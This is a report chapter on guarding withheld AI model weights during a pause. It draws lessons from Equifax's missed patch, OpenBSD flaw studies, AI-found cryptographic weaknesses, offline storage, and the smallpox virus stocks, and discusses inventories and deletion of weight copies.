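Even a well-funded security team has to keep up with newly discovered flaws in its software. The best-known failure to do so was at Equifax, one of the three main US credit reporting companies. In 2017, attackers used a flaw that already had a fix to take the personal data of 148 million people. Equifax was growing quickly at the time, so its case, unlike Twitter's, shows how patching can fail at a company that is not in financial trouble.

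### One missed fix at Equifax

On March 8, 2017, the US government's computer emergency team warned that attackers could take over servers running certain versions of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites. Both a fix and easy-to-use tools for exploiting the flaw were available. The next day, Equifax's security staff forwarded the warning to a list of more than 400 employees and told them to install the fix within 48 hours. GAO later reported that the list was out of date and the people who should have installed the fix never got the message. The website where customers disputed errors in their credit reports stayed vulnerable.

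About a week after the warning, Equifax scanned its systems for vulnerable copies of Struts and missed the one on the dispute site. The company had no complete inventory of its computers and software, so nobody could check the scan against a list of where Struts was running. According to GAO, outsiders had already probed the site on March 10. The attackers who stole the data got in on May 13, when the fix was about nine weeks overdue. They found unencrypted passwords, used them to reach dozens of other databases, and ran about 9,000 queries over 76 days.

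A monitoring device should have revealed the data leaving the network, but it couldn't inspect encrypted traffic because its digital certificate, a file that proves a computer's identity, had expired. The device let traffic through uninspected for 19 months, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), though GAO says the certificate had expired only about ten months before the breach. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates lapse, including 79 for monitoring important parts of its business. TechTarget quotes the committee's finding that staff noticed suspicious traffic immediately when they renewed the device's certificate on July 29.

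The committee's Republican staff, who wrote the report, called the breach "entirely preventable". Equifax disagreed with many of the findings and said the report contained significant inaccuracies, according to CBS News' *Equifax data breach was "entirely preventable," congressional report finds*. But GAO gives a similar sequence of events, so the main events aren't in much doubt.

The lapsed certificate resembles the broken camera at Y-12, and Equifax took even longer to fix it. If the device had blocked any traffic it couldn't inspect, the dispute site would have gone offline on the day the certificate expired, and somebody would probably have renewed it within hours. Equifax had customers to serve, but a developer storing withheld weights could accept that kind of interruption.

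Equifax had known for two years that its patching was poor. In 2015 its internal auditors counted more than 8,500 known flaws with overdue fixes, including more than 1,000 on systems reachable from the internet. Most were over 90 days old. The auditors also complained that the company used an "honor system", meaning that nobody checked whether staff had installed a fix. Managers promised to correct most of this by the end of 2016. In August 2017, after the breach, the audit department had still not formally followed up.

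The Equifax case is stronger evidence of neglect than of erosion, because a single audit can't show whether patching had got worse over the years or had always been bad.

### The arithmetic of patch debt

The balance behind patch debt is simple:

next month's backlog = this month's backlog + new flaws − fixes.

Suppose people discover 100 flaws a month in the software around a weight store, and the security team can fix 110, so it keeps up. If falling revenue leads managers to cut the team by a fifth, it can fix only 88 and falls behind by 12 a month, or 144 in a year. If the number of new flaws also doubles to 200, it falls behind by 112 a month, or 1,344 in a year. In this invented example, the extra flaws add far more to the backlog than the staff cut does.

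| New flaws per month | Fixes per month | Backlog after a year | Wait for a newly found flaw | Time to clear the backlog later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | None | Under a month | None |
| 100 | 88 | 144 | 1.6 months | 14 months |
| 200 | 110 | 1,080 | 10 months | 9 years |
| 200 | 88 | 1,344 | 15 months | 11 years |

The wait is the backlog divided by the number of fixes per month, if the team fixes flaws in the order they arrive. The last column applies if managers restore the full team and discoveries fall back to 100 a month. Recovery is slow because even the full team fixes only ten more flaws a month than are discovered. A developer that let its patching slip for a year could spend the rest of a long pause catching up, unless it hired more people than it had before the cuts.

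The raw count can make a backlog look more dangerous than it is. Attackers are known to have used only about one in twenty published flaws, and many of the others are in features that a given site doesn't use or on machines that an outsider can't reach. Equifax's former security chief told investigators that the nature of particular flaws mattered more than the total. He was right in principle. Even the reduced team in the example could easily fix the five or ten dangerous flaws that arrive each month if it knew which ones they were.

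Suppose, though, that the team wrongly dismisses one dangerous flaw in ten. At 200 new flaws a month, it would put about 12 dangerous flaws a year at the back of a queue more than a year long. A team with no backlog would make the same mistakes but fix the flaws within weeks, without ever noticing that it had misjudged them. Much of the harm from patch debt therefore comes from making errors of judgment last longer.

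A rising count of reported flaws can even be a good sign. After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, found and fixed 91 flaws by the end of 2016 and made the code much simpler. An auditor who looked only at the count would have concluded that OpenSSL was getting worse. For a paused developer, the age of the oldest serious flaw that an attacker could reach is a better measure than the total. Somebody outside the patching team should confirm that the fixes are in place.

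### OpenBSD and the case for old code

The strongest evidence that software can get safer over a long period comes from OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first of the 15 versions they studied. At least 61% of the lines in the last version also came unchanged from the first, released seven and a half years earlier.

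People reported 58 of the original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. In a statistical model fitted to the data, the rate fell from about one report every 20 days to one every 42. The model also suggests that people had found about 68% of the original flaws by the end, which would leave roughly 40 still hidden. The improvement was slow, and even among the flaws that people eventually reported, half went unreported for more than two and a half years.

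This contradicted the earlier paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, in which Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because it was a favorable case. They reasoned that if even its developers couldn't reduce the rate, less careful ones presumably couldn't either. The result therefore shows that software can improve with age, but it doesn't show that most software does.

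The trend has continued, however. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 2020, with 263 OpenBSD flaws, and added 1,630 from the web browser Firefox. Flaws per million lines of code generally fell in both programs. Newly written code showed no such trend, with some releases adding many flaws and others few. This is encouraging for a paused developer, because a freeze on new code prevents new mistakes while people keep removing old ones.

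A low number of reported flaws does not prove that few remain. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were looking for flaws or how skilled they were. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, analyzed a decade of flaws and found that the rate of discovery depended much more on factors outside the software than on its quality. In Shi and colleagues' data, people found hardly any flaws in OpenBSD from 2011 to 2013, but found more afterward. A year with few reported flaws in a weight store's software could mean that the software is sound or that nobody competent has looked at it.

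### When frozen code only gets older

OpenBSD became a little safer each time its developers fixed a reported flaw, but each discovery also made unpatched copies a little more dangerous. A copy of the first version installed in 1998 and never updated would have had 87 publicly known flaws by late 2005, although not all of them would have mattered on every machine.

A paused developer benefits only if its software suppliers keep writing fixes and its staff keep installing them. Suppliers eventually stop fixing old versions. OpenBSD supports each release for only about a year, and commercial products typically get several years. After that, people may still find flaws in the old version, and attackers can use fixes for newer versions to locate them, because the versions share so much code.

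A pause of several years could easily outlast some of these support periods. The developer would then have to keep an unsupported product or move to a new version, which would bring new code and new flaws. Equifax had put off this choice too long. In August 2017 an internal document warned that the company couldn't properly patch its old applications without moving them to current versions of the underlying software, and that this would create significant operational risk. Postponing an upgrade makes the next one harder, so a developer planning a long pause should choose software with the longest available support and schedule the upgrades from the start.

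Commercial data look less favorable than OpenBSD's. SoS-VO's *Apps Gain More Security Flaws as They Get Older* gives figures from Veracode showing that 32% of applications have flaws when Veracode first scans them and nearly 70% have at least one after five years in use. Veracode sells security testing, so it has an interest in the result. Many business applications also keep gaining features, and the summary refers to newly introduced flaws. The increase may therefore come mostly from changes to the software, in which case a store that added only fixes should do better.

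About 7% of security fixes in open-source software fail to close the hole completely, and nearly 5% damage the program in some way. If 7% of the 88 monthly fixes in the example failed, about six flaws a month would stay open but be recorded as closed. A paused developer has more time than most companies to test each fix before installing it, and it has no customers to disrupt if a server is down for an afternoon.

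### Flaws found by AI

All of these studies describe flaws that people found at human speed. Anthropic writes in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws without human help when it launched. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. People who cared a great deal about security had therefore missed it for almost the whole period covered by both studies. It's only one flaw, but it suggests that some of the old decline in reports came from human researchers running out of ideas while flaws remained in the software.

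Attackers were getting faster even before these models appeared. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time from the release of a fix to the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. In 2025 the telecommunications company Verizon reported that organizations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and that fixing them took a median of 32 days. Waiting a month to install a fix was already risky by 2023, and it is probably much riskier now that a model can work out from the fix how to attack systems that lack it.

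Officials and companies both expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to get worse. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June 2026 statement from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand: "The timeline is not years, it is months". The statement also urged leaders to make sure that their defenses would work during a real incident, unlike Equifax's monitor. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August industry letter whose signatories predicted more frequent and more complicated AI-assisted attacks in the months ahead. They also wrote that AI was helping defenders to fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years", and described a "defenders' window" for using it.

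The idea of a window makes sense if the software contains a limited number of flaws. Suppose a store's frozen software has 2,400 hidden flaws, and AI raises the rate of discovery from 100 a month to 200. Researchers would find the last one after 12 months instead of 24. A team that fixed 110 a month would then have 1,080 left to fix and would finish after about 22 months, slightly earlier than without AI. In the meantime, hundreds of publicly known flaws would remain unfixed. AI would leave the software cleaner in the end, and a team that could double its fixes for a year would avoid the dangerous period.

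In reality, the last flaws are harder to find than the first, and each generation of models may find some that the previous one missed. The example also assumes that everyone reports the flaws they find. A foreign intelligence service would keep its discoveries secret, so a store could look fully patched and still have a flaw that the service could exploit.

A paused developer has some advantages over such an attacker. It has its configuration files and much of its source code, it can scan every component before connecting it, and it can use AI to write and test fixes as well as to find flaws. It also has to defend only a small amount of software that hardly changes. The attacker needs only one flaw that the developer has missed, but a small system has fewer places where one could be.

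The danger depends largely on who else has paused. If every developer stopped improving its models, attackers and defenders would use roughly the same generation of AI, apart from any secret government projects. A developer that paused alone would scan its software with an aging model while its attackers used newer ones. It could buy access to a rival's latest model, but using it would reveal details of its defenses to a competitor.

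The withheld model might be the best tool available. In September OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A paused developer could similarly keep a dangerous model for its own defense, but running it would mean connecting the weights to other computers again. An older model already on sale would often be good enough for routine scanning.

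AI seems likely to help a developer that runs very little software around its weights and installs fixes within days. It would probably have done little for Equifax, which had already been warned about the flaw its attackers used and had a fix available, but hadn't installed it. If a developer couldn't install fixes promptly, AI would give it more warnings but would also give attackers more flaws to exploit.

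### The December 2026 cryptographic findings

Patching can't help with a weakness that nobody knows about yet. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced jointly that each company's tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the flaws are mathematical, they were there from the start, and a system using these methods was just as breakable in 2020 as it is today. Its level on RAND's scale can still fall, because attackers may now make the same discovery.

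The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. Most secure connections rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a network that others can watch. The common types are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Ma reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and advised organizations to assume that anything using either type could be at risk. The Financial Times, however, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

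Nobody has announced a practical attack. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the developers have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. British officials also see "no immediate threat", according to a second-hand quotation in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

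The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), these weaknesses do not affect the standards from NIST, the US standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to finish moving to these standards in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. In the statement, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call for everyone to speed up the transition.

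A developer in the third year of a pause would have found this very hard. Replacing cryptography means changing almost every program that makes a connection, checks a login or verifies an update, and a small team of custodians would have had to do in months what it had expected to do over years. The developer might also have heard about the problem late, because OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses through testing new models, which a developer in a complete pause wouldn't be doing. Such a developer would need somebody whose job included following outside research, and a reserve of money and engineers for sudden changes like this.

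An upgrade also can't protect data that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA warned in its December 2 advisory, which Tsai quotes, that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. If a spy recorded a model's weights as they traveled between two data centers in 2025, moving to better encryption in 2027 would not help. Recording terabytes from a private line is difficult, but a state could manage it. A developer should therefore check how every past transfer of the weights was encrypted and treat any that used the weak methods as a possible future theft. From now on, it should move the weights as rarely as it can.

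The encrypted files are probably safer, because programs usually encrypt stored data with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same secret key to lock and unlock it. The most common one, AES, scrambles data in repeated rounds. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a new way to attack a version of AES weakened by using fewer rounds. They also significantly weakened HAWK, a new method of signing digital messages designed to be safe from quantum computers. Neither result affects any system in use, but together they suggest that the methods meant to replace today's cryptography could also turn out to be insecure.

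Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, measures readiness more by how easily an organization can switch algorithms than by its faith in any one of them. To switch the cipher on stored model weights, the custodians would have to decrypt the files and encrypt them again. This would expose the weights in memory, so the custodians should rehearse the procedure on worthless files first. They would also have to find and destroy every copy under the old encryption, or a thief could take one of those instead.

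A worldwide pause wouldn't necessarily stop discoveries like these, because people can make progress in mathematics with existing models or without AI at all. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from finding the same things.

### Keeping the weights offline

The most thorough way to deal with patch debt is to take the weights offline. A developer could encrypt them, copy them to a few drives, lock the drives in a vault and erase every other copy. These drives would run no software that an attacker could exploit over a network. The custodians would still have to patch the door controls, the cameras and the computer they use to check the drives, but those might account for five new flaws a month instead of 100. Even if AI doubled that number, the reduced team, which can fix 88 a month, would have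 no backlog. Isolation also gives some protection if the encryption has an unknown weakness, because an attacker would still need to obtain the encrypted files to exploit it.

Offline storage needs some maintenance. Drives fail after a few years, so the custodians must keep several copies and periodically check that each is still readable. They can do this by comparing a file's checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, with its original value. Each check requires connecting a drive to a computer, which should be used for nothing else and never join a network. Somebody still has to bring in that computer's updates on portable devices. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is thought to have reached their disconnected control systems on such a device.

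The vault also makes physical theft more important. A thief could carry a drive out in a pocket and, if he lacked the key to read it, keep it until someone broke the encryption. The custodians should therefore treat a missing drive as a stolen model, even if the encryption is excellent.

A system that is switched off still falls behind on security patches, but this does no harm until someone switches it on again. After a five-year pause, the software that ran the model would have five years of publicly known flaws. Restarting the old servers and patching them afterward would expose the weights when the servers were most vulnerable. It would be much safer to build a new system, test it with a harmless model and only then connect the drives that hold the weights. The model's original software might not run on the new system, so the developer should budget for adapting it before the pause ends.

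The main drawback of offline storage is that nobody can study the model. This may not matter if the developer stopped for commercial reasons or expects to delete the weights eventually. But if the purpose of the pause is to find out whether the model is safe, offline storage stops the research that could answer the question. OpenAI evidently thought such research urgent, since it came first among the paused Astra jobs. If a government would end a pause only after researchers had shown that the model was safe, offline storage could make the pause permanent.

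Researchers could do some of the work on smaller or older models, although a smaller model may not show the behavior that caused the concern. The developer could also open the vault for scheduled sessions in an isolated room, load the weights onto machines with no outside connection, and erase the machines afterward. Researchers would find this slow and would soon ask for longer sessions, then for a permanent installation. Each request might be reasonable on its own, so the developer should decide before the first session how many hours to allow in total, and let someone outside the research team decide on any extension.

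Keeping one copy in a vault while researchers use another would protect the developer against losing the model. It would do almost nothing to prevent theft, because a thief would go after the researchers' copy.

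## Smallpox stocks kept under guard since the 1980s

Two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the world's only declared stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. They keep some of the virus in long-term storage and some as working samples for research, and neither has had a publicly known theft in about forty years. The virus is a closer match for model weights than uranium, because a thief could take a trace of it, grow more elsewhere and leave every vial in place. In the worst publicly known lapse, vials sat for decades in a room outside both laboratories, and the people who used the room didn't know they were there.

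### From many freezers to two

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) recorded the last natural case in 1977, but laboratories still had samples. A 1979 agreement required them to destroy their strains or transfer them to two designated laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014). WHO says two centers took in all known stocks during the mid-1980s. The American collection is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the Russian one is at Vector, a state research center near Novosibirsk in Siberia. Guarding two sites was much easier than guarding many, but laboratories could destroy or transfer only the samples that somebody knew about.

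Both laboratories that hold the virus belong to governments, so they have never needed it to earn money. An advisory committee that WHO set up in 1999 oversees all research with live virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO can refuse permission for a study even though its role is officially advisory, according to the news report *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (Talk With Rattan, 2025). The research has produced useful drugs. WHO told its member states in 2025 that regulators had approved tecovirimat in the United States in 2018 and NIOCH-14 in Russia in 2022. Member states also credited the research with benefits against mpox, a related disease then spreading in Africa, so governments have a current reason to keep funding it.

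Research probably also helps security by keeping the staff in practice. The Air Force's bomber crews fell out of practice when they stopped rehearsing nuclear work. But research means that people regularly handle live virus, which a sealed vault would avoid.

### Inspections since 2009

In 2007 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, ordered inspections of both laboratories every two years. WHO (2018) describes its May 2017 visit to CDC in detail. The inspectors stayed five days, and two of them entered the long-term storage area. They graded problems from Priority 1, where improvement is advisable, to Priority 3, where the laboratory must act immediately. A problem still open at the next visit affects how later problems are graded. Y-12 seems to have had no such rule, so repairing a broken camera there became no more urgent after six months.

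The inspectors found no Priority 3 problems in 2017. Trainers had not consistently signed training records, a Priority 2 problem left over from the previous visit. The inspectors praised CDC's electronic inventory, which keeps an automatic audit trail and is verified every year by federal regulators. They also picked a recording of a past transfer of material and checked whether staff had followed the written procedure. An AI developer could keep recordings of each vault opening for the same purpose.

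WHO usually schedules its visits for the annual shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the laboratory. Inspectors can then enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach, but they don't see anybody work with the virus. Two representatives of Vector attended the 2017 inspection as observers, but had to leave for the inspectors' private discussions and the results. In a joint pause, developers could send custodians to observe inspections of each other's stored model weights. A rival's custodians would quickly notice a neglected rule, but they would also learn something about the defenses.

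The United States put this arrangement at risk by withdrawing from WHO, a process it completed on January 22, 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). A year earlier, health experts had warned that leaving could end the inspections in Atlanta and the US chance to scrutinize the Russian stocks. WHO's inspectors nevertheless visited CDC from April 27 to May 1. WHO (2026) reported no problems that needed immediate correction, identified areas to strengthen and asked for an action plan. The visit is encouraging, especially compared with US-Russian nuclear cooperation, which shrank sharply in 2014. But WHO had already scheduled it by February 2025, so the next visit will better show whether inspections can continue after the withdrawal.

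The two-year inspection schedule has slipped before. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of four years and eight months. CDC went three years without a visit, from 2019 to 2022. The pandemic probably explains much of this. WHO inspected Vector again in November 2025. The published list starts in 2009, so it doesn't show how well Russia guarded the virus in 1998, when some of its nuclear institutes couldn't pay their guards.

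CDC's handling of a broken freezer is a good example of a temporary measure that ended properly. In April 2021 one of its long-term storage freezers failed, and staff moved the samples to another. *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection* quotes a committee report that says staff returned the samples on August 2, after repairs, and that WHO received written notice. Four months is a long time for a repair, but there was a record of where the samples had gone and when they came back.

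### The 2019 explosion at Vector

On September 16, 2019, during the long gap between inspections, a gas cylinder exploded at Vector while workers were refurbishing a sanitary inspection room. The fire spread through the ventilation system over more than 320 square feet, and one worker suffered third-degree burns, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Blast Rocks Russian Facility Storing Smallpox and Ebola Viruses*. Vector said that the blast had not damaged the building's structure and that nobody was doing biological work in the room. The local mayor said the building held no disease samples because of the repairs. According to Live Science's *Just 2 Labs in the World House Smallpox*, Vector also said the fire had not affected the building where it keeps its dangerous viruses.

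WHO told NPR (2019) that the explosion had not directly affected the smallpox laboratory and that it did not yet plan an extra inspection. No public evidence suggests that the stocks were harmed, but most of that evidence came from the institute and a local official, and WHO's list shows no inspection there for the next four years. After a fire at a data center that held withheld weights, an outside inspector should arrive within days, because firefighters and repair contractors would have been working near the machines while some of the usual locks and cameras were probably not working.

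### 327 vials in a cold room

On July 1, 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a cold-storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland, before his laboratory moved. He found 12 cardboard boxes that didn't belong to him on a shelf in the back corner, opened one, and saw a vial with the typed label "variola". The boxes held 327 glass vials, six of which contained smallpox virus.

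Those six were labeled with dates from 1947 to 1959. CDC's tests confirmed that the virus in at least two was still viable, according to a joint CDC and FBI investigation in NIH's *Draft Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel Supplement to Appendices E F*. The campus had a fence, cameras and guards. The cold room had a lock, but staff couldn't remember anybody using it, and there was no record of who went in or what was on the shelves. Staff gave conflicting accounts of whether NIH routinely inspected the FDA's laboratories in the building, but the scientists knew of no inspection of a cold room. One scientist's name was on the door, but only as a volunteer contact for problems with the room, with no responsibility for its contents.

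Nobody knows how the boxes got there. FDA (2016) dates the whole collection to between about 1946 and 1964, but the building was built in 1968, so somebody must have brought them from elsewhere. In 1972, an NIH division that worked in the building became part of the FDA. When the scientist who later found the vials started using the room in 1992, it already contained other people's things.

The FDA missed two obvious chances to find the vials. It made no complete inventory in 1980, when WHO was gathering the world's stocks, or in 2003, when new federal rules on dangerous pathogens took effect. In *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*, Bernard, who chaired the outside panel that reviewed the incident for NIH, lists similar failures at NIH and unclear responsibilities between the two agencies. The panel found no sign of malicious intent and no harm to anyone's health, but it never learned who had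 owned the vials. The panel also found, according to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*, that officials had dealt with earlier stray samples case by case without looking for a common cause.

An FDA official carried the vials across the campus in a cardboard box and heard them clinking together, but NIH then locked them in a secure laboratory and alerted the FBI and CDC the same evening. CDC destroyed the smallpox vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched. The series of letters marked on the boxes had two missing, so investigators thought at least two more boxes might be unaccounted for. Searches of the building's other cold rooms found nothing.

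Obscurity probably protected the vials, since a thief had no reason to look for them. It would protect a forgotten checkpoint much less, because an intruder in a company's network could search for very large files without knowing what was there.

### An inventory of weights

The declared smallpox stocks had their own guards, records and visiting inspectors, but the Bethesda vials had only the general security of the campus and building because no inventory included them. A developer that concentrates on its main weight store could similarly overlook other weights it may have, such as training checkpoints, automatic backups, compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware, and copies held by cloud providers or outside testers.

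The FDA's remedies would adapt fairly easily, although the adaptation below is an analogy and does not come from any AI developer's practice.

| FDA rule for dangerous samples | Equivalent for model weights |
|---|---|
| One named person is responsible for each storage unit | One named custodian is responsible for each storage system |
| Departing scientists transfer or destroy their samples | Departing researchers transfer or delete their checkpoints |
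| A central electronic inventory lists every sample | A register lists each copy's location, checksum, encryption key and expiry date |
| Auditors arrive unannounced | Auditors search storage unannounced, including systems that should hold no weights |
| A discrepancy leads to an immediate vial-by-vial count | An unlisted or missing copy leads to a full search |

Software could do most of the recording. The program that saves a checkpoint could also add it to the register and block any file without an owner. After the expiry date, the system would delete the copy unless someone gave a reason to keep it.

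The auditors have to check that each copy in the register is still where it should be, and also search the disks for copies that nobody listed. A similar search of every shelf would have found the Bethesda vials decades earlier. Comparing checksums finds only exact duplicates, since a compressed or separately encrypted copy has a different checksum. The auditors should therefore also ask for an explanation of every very large file or group of files, and compare the total space in use with the total in the register.

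Two independent searches would give a rough idea of how many copies are still missing. If the first finds *a* unlisted copies, the second finds *b*, and *m* of these appear in both, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m.

Suppose one team finds 20 unlisted copies and another finds 15, including 12 that the first team also found. The estimated total is 25, and the teams have found 23 between them, so about two are probably still hidden. This method works only if the teams search independently and every copy has a similar chance of being found. If both teams skip the same old backup tapes, as every inspector apparently skipped the cold rooms, the estimate will be too low. An outside evaluator with access to the company could run the second search, since they are less likely to share the staff's assumptions about which places are not worth checking.

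Copies held by partners are harder to check. A developer can write deletion dates and inspection rights into its contracts, but a cloud provider's backup system may have copied the files without anyone at either company realizing. Unlike the smallpox laboratories, a developer can encrypt each copy with its own key from the start. Destroying that key makes every backup of the copy unreadable, including forgotten ones. This fails if someone has saved the key elsewhere or made an unencrypted copy.

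The best time to make the inventory is the first few weeks of a pause, while the people who trained the model still work at the company and remember where they stored things. By 2014 nobody could say who had owned the vials. A company that lost half its staff as quickly as Twitter did could lose track of who owned a checkpoint within months.

### The debate over destroying the virus

Destroying the remaining stocks would remove the need to guard them. According to WHO, its member states decided in 1996 to destroy them in June 1999. By then, however, fears had grown that a few countries were hiding samples for use as weapons, and in 1999 WHO instead approved research at the two laboratories to develop better defenses against the disease (Tucker, *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*). In 2002 the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* authorized "further, temporary, retention" for research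 that was supposed to be time-limited. In 2024 the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus, with a review planned for 2029 or sooner.

Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus argue mainly that the research is unfinished. Grant reports in *Researchers* that three scientists led by Inger Damon of CDC made this case. WHO's advisory committee recommended in 2024 that both centers develop more antiviral drugs, partly because resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in rare cases of prolonged mpox treatment. Fear of hidden stocks strengthens the argument for keeping the virus. US intelligence agencies believe Russia probably hides some for military use. If so, destroying the declared samples would leave other countries with fewer means of preparing for an attack.

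Supporters of destruction argue first that an accident or theft remains possible as long as the stocks exist. Keeping the virus also adds to suspicion, since each government can wonder what the other is doing with it. Gronvall and Sell called for destruction in *Destroy All Samples of the Smallpox Virus* while Russia was spreading false stories about secret weapons laboratories. Supporters can also point out that the research has already produced drugs and vaccines, so each further year may bring less benefit for the same risk.

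Genetic sequencing complicates the arguments for both destroying the stocks and keeping them. The laboratories have sequenced many of their samples, and a skilled team might one day rebuild the virus from that information. Destruction would then be less final, but scientists would also lose less by it.

The research argument has some force, but some of the people who make it have the most to lose from destruction. Damon worked for one of the two laboratories that hold the virus, and those laboratories propose the studies that the committee reviews. They may well be right about the science. Still, 27 years after the June 1999 deadline, there is no date for destruction, and a developer that kept a dangerous model "temporarily" for safety research could also have no date for deleting it years later.

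### Deleting frontier models

A proposal for an enforceable AI pause, published in September 2026, includes deleting some models. Its author took the idea from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year from a bomb. The pause would keep everyone at least two to three years from dangerous AI, such as systems that could fully automate AI research or help someone release a new deadly virus. The author's instinct was that this would require destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, because strong models speed up work on their successors, and rivals can use their answers to train cheaper models.

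Deleting those models would end the problem of guarding their weights, because no lapse in security can expose a file that no longer exists. But the developer would lose the model, including any research that might have shown whether it was safe. A company with a model already on sale would also lose the income from it, so it would resist deletion much more than the owner of a withheld model.

The proposal would delay dangerous AI by less than it first appears. Nobody can withdraw models whose weights are already public, and the author estimates that the best of these are only six to eight months behind the leading closed models. A developer that kept its code and training data could also train the deleted model again if it had enough chips. It would therefore still have to protect its methods, and the pause would need controls on computing power.

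Verifying deletion would be as difficult as it is with smallpox. Inspectors can watch a company erase its disks, as WHO watched CDC destroy the Bethesda vials, but this doesn't prove that no other copy exists. The proposal may even encourage developers to keep secret copies, because the authority in charge could order the deletion of further models to restore the safety margin if someone leaked a more efficient training method. Governments might suspect one another of keeping secret copies even if nobody had.

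Most of a developer's copies don't raise these questions. WHO (2004) noted that its advisory committee had recommended destroying samples of related viruses that scientists had no good reason to keep, while the argument over smallpox itself continued. A developer could likewise delete old checkpoints, surplus backups and partners' copies in the first months of a pause, and keep only the few encrypted drives it needs to preserve the model offline until somebody decides what to do with it.
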